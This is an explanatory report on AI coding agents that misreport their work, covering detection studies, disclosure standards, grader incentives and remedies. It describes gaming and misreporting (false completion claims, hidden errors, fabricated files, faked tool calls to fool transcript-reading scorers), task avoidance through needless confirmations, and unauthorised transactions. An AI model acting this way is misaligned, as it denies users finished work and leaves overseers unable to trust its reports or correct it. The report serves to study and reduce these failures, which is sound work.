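Yang and colleagues used their categories to build FaithDetector, a program that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims, compares each one with the record of the agent's earlier work, and gives evidence for any it flags. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the sampled reports and compared it with the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

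| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms into one score and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. The results imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful, so FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of about 480.

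FaithDetector is accurate enough to tell a user where to look, but not to replace the user's own check. Some of its false alarms came from being too strict. In one case, the agent said that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't confirmed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the detector and their own labels may share errors. If both missed the same false claims, the true detection rate would be lower than the reported one.

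### A measurement that failed its check

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its final report covers in all 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. Reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so most of the omissions are ordinary summarising. Reports covered only slightly less of the work, by 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is weak evidence of a problem with the code.

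When an agent departed from its original plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had actually done. The measure is coarse because it reduces every action to one of six types, such as reading or writing. But the result suggests that a final report matching the plan is not enough to show that the agent followed it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims had no support in the record. They matched some claims to actions with fixed rules and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge most of the rest. By this method, 35.3% of claims were unsupported. They then checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, but they accepted only 36. Their verdicts matched the model's in 56% of cases, with a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

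They therefore report the 35.3% without drawing conclusions from it, and say it is more likely to be too low than too high. It is a share of claims, not of sessions or reports, so its similarity to the 34.7% and 37.24% from the other two studies means little. The hand check can't replace it, because the researchers took its 99 claims only from those the rules couldn't settle, and chose them to cover each of the model's possible verdicts.

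The hand check found some clear cases. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes, but its log contained no push.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports, out of incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports, out of all reviews | 54.6% |
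| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Its own sessions with any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce | SWE-chat sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |

The reported rate depends most on how a false report is defined. Transluce's judge assessed the same SWE-chat sessions under two definitions, so the stricter definition alone lowered the rate from 34.7% to 1.8%, a factor of 19. Quoting 1.8% as the rate of false reports leaves out about 95% of the sessions in which the agent oversold its work.

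The highest figure, 80.4%, applies only when an agent has already left files unread. If agents left one everyday task in ten incomplete and misled the user in 80% of those cases, only 8% of all their reports would be misleading in this way. An agent's reports could therefore be reliable on most tasks even if they are usually misleading on the ones it doesn't finish.

The tasks also differ. OverclaimBench consists entirely of long reviews, whereas real sessions include many small edits that an agent can easily finish. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on small repositories, each with a shortcut that looked like finished work. Most of the 14 never took the shortcut and reported the job as done in 12 runs. Twelve runs is a small number, and an agent that did this a fifth of the time would still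 have a 7% chance of a clean record. But the contrast with OverclaimBench is large enough to suggest that agents overclaim much less on short tasks. (Tests that use impossible tasks or missing inputs raise a separate issue, because there the agent has no way to finish.)

Differences between users and their projects could explain why Transluce's own sessions had a sixth of the overselling in SWE-chat, though the study doesn't identify the cause. A single user can also have a large effect on the results. When Transluce measured how often agents evade checks on their work, a related behaviour, almost half of the severe cases came from one person's sessions, possibly because those sessions had explicit rules about code review.

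The studies also differ in how well they can detect gaps. OverclaimBench has a list of the files, so it can identify which ones the agent never opened. In a real session, a judge has to work out what the agent should have done and then search the whole record for something missing. Transluce found this so difficult that it decided not to measure laziness. Its figures, and probably those of Yang and colleagues, are therefore likely to miss much of the work that agents silently leave incomplete, which OverclaimBench was designed to find.

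Finally, the studies covered different models. Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling, while OverclaimBench tested later Claude models and models from other companies. The lower rates in SWE-chat are therefore not evidence that older models were more honest. The studies also cannot establish which model is best in ordinary use, because developers gave different models different work. Transluce suggests replaying the same tasks with each model. If the tasks came from real sessions and the researchers specified in advance what counted as complete work, such a test would also give a better estimate of how often users receive a misleading report.

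Both figures of around 35% come from SWE-chat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they came from separate sources. The developers in SWE-chat work on public code and chose to record their sessions, and Yang and colleagues note that sessions whose results the developer abandoned may be missing. Agents used inside companies could do better or worse.

### What developers disclose

Developers have begun to track false completion claims in their own models. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. They give no rates from these cards and cite no comparable measure from Google. Rates would be hard to compare unless the companies used the same tasks and definitions.

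In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for disclosing individual cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. The cases include models that concealed mistakes and fabricated data, according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes* (2026). A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a simpler case, in which an assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background, gave delivery times and made up progress. These reports show that the behaviour also occurs outside file reviews, but OpenAI cautions that individual cases are not evidence of how often it happens.

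## When partial work is acceptable and what must be disclosed

Partial work is sometimes the right result. The user may have set a spending limit, a file may be corrupted, or the next step may need a decision that only the user can make. In each case, the report needs to identify what is missing so that the user can finish, check or reassign it.

### What the user loses

Suppose the agent reviewing the billing system reads 25 of the 40 files. Each unread file has a 10% chance of containing a serious defect, and each undetected defect costs the user $500. A programmer needs ten minutes to check a file, which costs $10 at $60 an hour. Sending the agent back to read all 15 unread files costs about $1. Either check finds 80% of the defects. The table counts only defects in the 15 unread files.

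| What the user believes and does | Cost of checking | Expected cost of missed defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the agent read everything, checks nothing | $0 | $750 | $750 |
| Suspects a gap but not where, checks all 40 files by hand | $400 | $150 | $550 |
| Knows which 15 files are unread, checks them by hand | $150 | $150 | $300 |
| Knows which 15 files are unread, sends the agent back | $1 | $150 | $151 |

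The agent did the same work in every row, but saying nothing about the unread files costs this user up to $599 more than listing them. A vague warning that "coverage may be incomplete" helps much less than the list, because it leaves the user in the second row. Someone checking an AI's work can't tell in advance whether it contains a mistake or where to look for one. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, describes this problem in an article quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026).

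Disclosure matters less when the missing part carries little risk. Checking a file by hand is worth the $10 only if the chance of a defect is above 2.5%. If the chance were 1%, a sensible user might leave the files unchecked, and would then lose the same $75 on average with or without the list.

### What an adequate disclosure contains

A useful disclosure covers what the agent did, what it didn't do, why, and how the gap affects the conclusion. It also has to be where the user will see it. For the billing review, the report could begin like this:

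"I read 25 of the 40 files and found nine defects. I did not open the 15 files in the exports folder, listed below, because I reached your spending limit. Those files calculate the final invoice totals, so I can't tell you whether Friday's invoices will be correct."

The user can see from the reason how to fix the problem, in this case by raising the limit. The last sentence is the easiest to leave out and may be the most important, because a user who doesn't know the code can't tell what the exports folder does.

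Now suppose the agent begins its report with two pages of findings under headings with check marks, and writes in the second-to-last paragraph that "coverage of some peripheral modules was limited". This is technically a disclosure, but "limited" could mean that the agent read the files quickly, and "peripheral" is a judgement about files it never opened. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research describes similar reports. The agents often mentioned a gap somewhere inconspicuous, such as a limitations section, but generally didn't make it clear that they had simply skipped part of the task.

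### How auditors report a gap

Financial auditors have formal rules for this situation. International Standard on Auditing 705 covers cases in which an auditor can't get enough evidence, which it also calls a limitation on the scope of the audit. The cause may be the timing of the auditor's work, a restriction by the company's managers, or something outside the company's control, such as a fire that destroyed its records.

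Suppose a company reports $10 million of stock, and its auditor was appointed too late to watch the year-end count at a warehouse holding $2 million of it. The auditor first has to look for other evidence, for example by counting the stock now and working backwards through sales and deliveries. If that works, the auditor has no limitation to report. If it doesn't, and the possible error is material (large enough to affect readers' decisions), the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects of the missing evidence and explaining the qualification immediately afterwards. If the possible effects are also pervasive, as they could be if nearly all of the company's assets were in that warehouse, the auditor gives no opinion on the accounts.

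An agent could use the same distinction. If the 15 unread files only format dates, it can report on the billing system and state that the report excludes those files. If the unread files calculate the invoice totals, it should list the defects it found but give no verdict on whether the system is safe to use.

An auditor who could have counted the stock in a warehouse but didn't bother can't make up for it with a qualified opinion. However, auditors routinely test samples of transactions, and this isn't a limitation if the sample is good enough to support the opinion. An agent could likewise sample files if the user wanted a general impression of the code, but not if the user asked for every defect.

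### Tests with missing images and broken tools

Some tests give a model a task it can't complete, and the right response is to say that it can't. OpenAI took questions about charts in scientific papers, deleted the charts, and measured how often models answered anyway. It also tested models with a browsing tool that returned only errors, and with coding tasks that had an obstacle the models couldn't remove. The table shows how often each model gave a deceptive response. The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2.

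| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted charts | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54%, or 89% with strict answer formats |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 18% | 26% |

GPT-5 did much better than o3 after OpenAI trained it to admit when it couldn't do a task, but two later models did worse when asked about charts that had been deleted. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough, because only the later tests separated strict formats from lenient ones. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's result to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the chart is missing. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the time when the format was lenient, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1.

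These tests deliberately create unusual situations. In real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's monitors found deception of any kind in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. So a model can become more honest in everyday use while getting worse at handling one kind of missing input.

Results for newer models are also uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-6 Astra seems to be a clear improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), with both models at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge an unavailable search tool ten times as often as Astra and misrepresented its coding work four times as often.

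In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues ran a broader test with 200 tasks and 11 models from several companies. The table gives averages across the models.

| Obstacle | Runs in which the agent hid the problem |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 63% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is nearby | 54% |
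| The agent has no tool for downloading the document | 72% |
| The document doesn't exist | About 60% |

When the document didn't exist, agents created a fake one and presented it as the download in about 45% of runs. GPT-5 never did this and always reported that the document was missing. But when the file reader was broken, it hid the problem in 62.5% of runs, so its honesty about one obstacle didn't carry over to the other. All 11 models are now more than a year old.

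Guo and colleagues scored generously, counting an agent as honest if its report, or even the fake file itself, contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote fake files and labelled them. A user who reads only the report would miss a label inside a file, so the share of runs without adequate disclosure was probably higher than these figures.

When Guo and colleagues removed strict answer formats for three of the models, the share of runs that hid the problem fell by 23 to 40 percentage points. A developer who requires a bare number or a multiple-choice letter should also allow an answer such as "could not read the file".

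### Partial data and unclear errors

An agent seems more likely to hide a problem when it has some of the data than when it has none. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduced faults into 2,100 runs with four models. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78% of runs ended with an honest report of failure. Agents made up more when a fault returned part of the data. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the "total revenue across all rows", although the correct total was $48,750.

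The 25-file review is more like the half-read table than the locked file, because the agent has enough material to write a convincing report. Of the four models, DeepSeek-V4 confidently gave a wrong answer in 5.5% of the runs with faults, and the other three did so in 19% to 26%.

An agent may not detect that anything went wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure. When it was, agents reported the failure honestly.

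Clearer error messages would therefore prevent many of these false reports, but they wouldn't help much with skipped files. The agents Smyth and colleagues tested had working tools, and their own records showed which files they hadn't opened.

### Whether disclosure is enough

One can reasonably argue that an agent has done its duty if it says clearly what it left out, because the user isn't misled and can decide what to do next. In the billing example, a user with a list of the unread files can avoid most of the loss for $1.

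Greenblatt disagrees, arguing in the Redwood Research post that an agent that skips part of a task without a good reason is misaligned even if it discloses the omission, although disclosure makes the behaviour "substantially better".

Greenblatt's view is more convincing for the 40-file review. If reading the other 15 files costs $1 and the agent has the permission, time and money, the user gains nothing from getting a list of them instead. They have to read the report, send the agent back and wait. If the agent ran overnight, they may have lost a day. An agent could also meet a standard that required only disclosure by reviewing one file and honestly naming the other 39.

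Guo et al. and Smyth et al. set out to measure whether a model's report is honest, which depends on what it discloses. A model could score perfectly on their measures and still leave most of its work undone, so tests of honesty need a separate measure of completion.

One way to judge whether a gap is justified is to ask whether the agent could have closed it with its permissions and budget. The 2026 paper *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes an agent that might have been able to. It was leading a team and had to draft a legal document, but had only two of the source documents. It planned to make the missing sources "prominent" in its memorandum, which is good disclosure, but it contacted none of its three colleagues, one of whom had the missing commitment letter. In another run, an agent that had four of eight source documents asked a colleague for the rest.

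Agents can even use disclosure as an excuse for not finishing the work. Greenblatt found that when an AI reviewer pointed out unfinished work, agents sometimes replied that it was a documented limitation and so didn't need fixing.

### Needless caveats and check-ins

An agent can also disclose too much. If a report begins with 12 caveats and 11 concern minor matters such as untested browser versions, the user may miss the one about the invoice totals. Agents can borrow the auditor's idea of materiality and put a gap at the top of the report if knowing about it could change what the user does. Minor gaps can go in a list at the end.

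Asking for permission too often can be a way of avoiding work. Greenblatt describes agents that, when given further tasks, often wouldn't do some part of them without explicit confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests for deceptive behaviour. An unnecessary question can suggest that the agent is unable to continue when it could, though the label seems harsh because a question isn't a false statement. In its later system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI calls the behaviour "task avoidance" and counts it only when the agent could already act and neither a policy nor an ambiguity in the request calls for a pause.

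If the agent in the billing review asked a question before each file, answering would take 40 minutes of the user's time at a minute per answer, which costs $40. An overnight run would stop at the first question. Reading files uses few resources and changes nothing, so the agent should read them without asking.

Check-ins are more useful before actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI tested models on simulated office work with and without a policy on when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, because that model was already more careful. An agent that finds a defect in the billing code should report it without asking, but get approval before it issues refunds to customers.

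## How graders can reward the appearance of completion

An agent that leaves files unread but reports a complete review may do so partly because of its training. On long tasks, the grader used in training may see the final report but not all the work behind it. A confident account of partial work can then score higher than an honest one, and rewarding such accounts makes false claims more common.

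### How a false claim earns a high score

Suppose a developer trains an agent on reviews like the one of the 40 billing files. The agent attempts the review eight times, and the grader reads only the reports. In two attempts, the agent reads all 40 files and says so. In the other six, it stops after 26 files. By chance, three of those six reports name the unread files, and the other three say "I reviewed all 40 files". The grader can't tell the three false claims of a complete review from the two true ones, so it gives all five a score of 1. It gives the three honest accounts of partial work 0.5.

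Under the GRPO formula, each report with a score of 1 has an advantage of +0.77, and each honest partial report has one of −1.29. Training makes the false sentence more probable and the admission less probable, so more of the agent's incomplete attempts will end with a false claim in the next round. This happens even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

Smyth and colleagues point out that agents often get a single score for a whole attempt, so training can reinforce a step that nobody checked. Scoring each step separately would help, but a grader also needs evidence from the agent's record, because a convincing report doesn't prove that the agent did the work.

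### Finish, disclose or claim completion

An agent partway through a task can finish it, stop and disclose the gap, or stop and claim completion. Suppose finished work scores 1 and disclosed partial work scores d. A false claim scores 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it, which happens with probability p. Finishing also has a cost, e, which covers anything in training that makes extra work unattractive, such as a length penalty or the risk of hitting the context limit. The average rewards are:

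- Finish: 1 − e
- Stop and disclose: d
- Stop and claim completion: 1 − p

The false claim pays best when p is less than both e and 1 − d. The table uses d = 0.5.

| Chance of catching a false claim | Average reward for a false claim | Best option if finishing costs 0.2 | Best option if finishing costs 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | Claim completion | Claim completion |
| 30% | 0.7 | Finish | Claim completion |
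| 60% | 0.4 | Finish | Disclose |

When finishing a task takes little effort, the grader only has to catch more than 20% of false claims of completion to make them a bad choice for the agent. When finishing takes a lot of effort, the grader has to catch more than half, and the agent then does best by stopping and admitting that the work is unfinished.

Giving more credit for honesty doesn't fully solve this. If disclosed partial work scored 0.9, false claims would earn the most on average only if the grader caught fewer than 10% of them. But the agent would also earn more by stopping and disclosing than by finishing the easier task, which earns 0.8. A developer who wants finished work has to keep d, the score for disclosed partial work, below 1 − e, the reward for finishing, and must then rely on catching false claims or punishing them. If a false claim that the grader catches scores −1 instead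 of 0, the average reward for false claims falls to 1 − 2p, and the grader needs to catch only half as many, which is 10% for the easier task and 25% for the harder one.

Training reinforces options the agent happens to try rather than calculating these averages, so an agent that never made a false claim in training would never get a reward for one.

### Four explanations

Specification gaming means doing what the reward measures instead of what the developer intended. The eight reviews above are an example. If specification gaming is the main cause of overclaiming, false claims should earn high scores during training, be most common on work that graders check poorly, and become rarer when graders can see what the agent did.

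Goal misgeneralisation means learning the wrong goal because it led to the same behaviour as the right one throughout training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Similarly, if an agent finishes every task in training, doing the work and reporting it as done always go together, and the agent may learn only to report. False claims would then appear later, on longer or more tedious tasks. A better grader would not have helped, because there would have been no false claims to catch during training.

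In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt attributes this behaviour to apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to look successful at the expense of being successful. Greenblatt suspects that most of it comes from a "kludge of motivations that perform well in training" rather than a single coherent goal. For example, agents chose narrow tests that were sure to pass instead of tests of the whole program, perhaps because failed tests had coincided with low rewards. One agent ran a setup script that printed errors, reported that the task was done, and acknowledged the failure only when asked.

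Greenblatt thinks the main cause is poor grading of work that is hard to check, so this explanation overlaps with specification gaming. The difference is that, in this explanation, the model has learned a collection of habits. That should produce uneven behaviour, such as making excuses to an AI reviewer but admitting the same gap to a person. Correcting one habit might leave the others in place. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers fixed the grading of their existing training tasks.

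The remaining possibility is that agents can't keep track of what they have done. If so, they should sometimes report less work than they did, more capable models should make fewer false claims, and an agent that has opened almost every file should misreport its work more often than one that has opened a few. The last prediction doesn't fit the OverclaimBench results, where false claims were about as common after very little reading as after nearly complete reading. Agents also usually admit a gap when asked. Limited ability better explains missed defects and repairs that the agent wrongly believes have worked.

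METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest agent tasks, according to Smyth and colleagues. This fits all four explanations, because hard tasks take a lot of work to finish, are difficult to grade, differ from much of the training and are more likely to exceed the agent's ability.

### Evaluators with a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed mathematically what happens when human evaluators see only part of an agent's work. In their model, an evaluator compares two attempts, guesses what happened out of sight, and tends to choose the one that seems better. Standard training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it rewards an attempt s according to

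G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

O(s) is what the evaluator saw, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability they give to each sequence of events s′ that could have produced it. G(s′) is the true value of those events. The sum is therefore how good the attempt looks to the evaluator, as opposed to its true value, G(s).

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing an agent with a reference agent. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the reference and evaluators overestimate it more. It shows overjustification if it performs worse than the reference but evaluators underestimate it less, for example because it spends too much effort demonstrating its work. Suppose training produces an agent that looks as good as possible but isn't optimal, and the optimal agent looks worse. They prove that the trained agent must show at least one of these faults relative to the optimal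 agent, provided that the same events always look the same to evaluators.

In one example, an agent installs two pieces of software, and an evaluator reads the log. The agent can hide error messages from the second installation. If the log shows nothing about that installation, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will prefer that log to one with a visible error, which teaches the agent to hide errors. In small simulations, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

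A report that doesn't mention 14 unread files is much like the silent log. The theory applies less directly to explicit overclaims, because Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, not on what the agent says about it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea with people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models either to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, or to write programs. For the questions, they used one reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate how people in a pilot study had checked them.

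They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after this training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
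| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct outputs barely changed, but the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

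Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect grader, which rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed the full set of tests. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness improved, and the judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the original graders. This is good evidence that the flawed graders made the models more misleading. However, the experiment measured whether people believed wrong answers, not whether agents made false claims about their own work.

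### AI graders and transcripts

Some graders are AI models, and a false report can mislead them too. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes AI reviewers whose ratings sometimes had surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because runs in which the AI cheated and overstated its results achieved less but looked better. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, training would favour those runs.

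A grader that can see the agent's record can catch more false claims. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 coding tasks, uses GPT-6 Sol to read the transcript, inspect and run the code, and judge whether the agent reported its work truthfully. The benchmark only tests agents, but a similar grader used in training would raise p in the three-option example.

Even a transcript is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

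### OpenAI's explanation of o3's false claims

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Gizmodo's *The End of Bullshit AI* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging, when it launched GPT-5, that models "may learn to lie about successfully completing a task". OpenAI can inspect its own graders, so its explanation deserves some weight, but it is not the result of a controlled experiment.

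OpenAI responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. GPT-5 gave deceptive responses less often than o3, as we would expect if the explanation is right, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grader.

The improvement also didn't prevent false claims about long but feasible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, and they still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. Training on impossible tasks may teach a model to disclose incomplete work when it can't finish, but not when it could finish with more effort, as in a file review.

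OpenAI has also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write "confessions" that report how well it followed its instructions and where it cut corners. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* reports that the confessions are very likely to be accurate and that most of their errors come from honest confusion. This is further evidence that false reports don't come mainly from a lack of ability.

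### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They call this dependence reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to observe when the grader and the developer prefer the same behaviour, so they tested cases where the two preferences conflict.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between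 keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

Højmark and colleagues did this with early and late versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
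| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so most of its gap came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

They also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional EU law. When the other three conflicted, its choices changed comparatively little. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b. After it learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests, the gap in favour of the grader on one style choice rose from 33 to 86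 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the same gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach more than fixed habits. If a model broke its promise purely out of habit, new information about the grader should have made little difference. However, the results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning might have changed more than the models' beliefs about graders. The experiment also didn't change the grader itself or measure false claims of completion.

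### The missing experiment

Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may score an honest report of partial work below a false claim of completion, but they did not test whether this causes overclaiming. No published experiment seems to have changed only the grader and then measured overclaiming.

An experiment could train four copies of one model, two on short reviews that they always finish and two on long reviews that they often leave incomplete. Within each pair, one copy's grader would see only the final report, and the other's would also see which files that copy had opened. All four copies would then do the same new, long reviews.

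If specification gaming is the main cause, overclaims should be common only in the copy that trained on long reviews with the report-only grader. If the cause is goal misgeneralisation, both copies that trained on short reviews should overclaim, whatever their graders saw. If agents can't keep track of their work, all four copies should overclaim at similar rates. To test for a collection of separate habits, the researchers could check whether a copy that no longer overclaims still makes excuses or avoids difficult tests.

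A simpler experiment could test the first step alone. Researchers could take honest reports of partial work, replace only the admission that the work is unfinished with a claim that it is complete, and give both versions to the graders that developers use in training. *Signed RL Environments* (2026), which describes training tasks for agents, applies a similar check to its own graders. It requires them to give scripted cheats a score of 0, on the grounds that rewarding a cheat teaches the model to use it.

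## Ways to get complete work and what they cost

Users can ask for complete work in the prompt or have the harness check for it, and developers can reward it in training. Sometimes a small change is enough, such as asking for unified diffs or raising the effort setting. But the long, loosely specified projects in Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research needed several remedies at once, which made the work slower and the output longer.

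### Instructions in the prompt

An explicit list makes gaps easier to see. For the billing review, the user could name all 40 files and say that the job is done when every file has an entry, either a list of its defects or a note that the agent did not open it. A skipped file would then have no entry.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how much naming a missing item helps AI reviewers, though they didn't test the agents doing the work. They removed one branch of the logic from each of 15 correct code changes. GPT-4.1 rejected 53% of the damaged versions without help and all of them when the prompt named the missing piece. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, went from 7% to 100%. But someone has to know what to name, which is easy for files in a folder and hard for the unusual inputs a program should handle.

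General appeals for thorough work are less effective. Greenblatt instructed the agent to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, but Opus 4.5 often did not follow these instructions. Instructions against cheating also have a limited effect. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, such an instruction cut cheating on impossible coding problems from 45.0% to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview.

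### Checklists, stop hooks and restart loops

Greenblatt next required the agent to go through a checklist before finishing. This helped somewhat, but the agent would fix a few problems and then skip the remaining steps, so Greenblatt made it return to the top of the list after every fix. Repeatedly telling the agent to fix problems instead of leaving them for future work also helped, but the agent still made excuses.

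A stop hook is code that runs when the agent tries to finish and can send it back to work. Greenblatt's hook let the agent exit only after it wrote a sentence like "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist". The agent followed the checklist poorly without the hook, but with the hook it sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. The hook checks only for the words, so the agent can exit even if the sentence is false.

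A hook like this also gives the agent no honest way to stop when it can't finish a task. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a hook by giving eight models repair tasks with obstacles, such as a source folder that only an administrator could change. Agents typically had enough evidence that they were stuck by about step 8 of 80, but on tasks that needed outside help, a third of runs still used all 80 steps.

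The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person and told agents when to use it. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests after that point, such as guessing passwords, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool caused a few premature handoffs, and one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used it. About 36% of the handoff notes only partly described the agent's progress and what it had tested, so agents still need a template for the note.

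A restart loop, which some developers call the "Ralph Wiggum" method, uses a script or hook to restart the agent whenever it stops. Suppose the agent has 40 files to read and each run covers 65% of those still unread. The first run leaves 14 files, the second about five, and the fourth fewer than one on average. But this works only if each new run starts with a record of which files remain. An agent that always skips the same seven long files could be restarted many times without ever opening them.

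The loop also needs a good rule for when to end. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studied how agents respond when asked to refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, or 15%. A loop that ends when the agent finds nothing more to change might therefore continue long after the useful work is done.

### Smaller tasks with fresh context

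Greenblatt also used a planning agent that split the project into smaller tasks, reviewed each result and created a new task for anything missing. A new agent with an empty context window then did that task.

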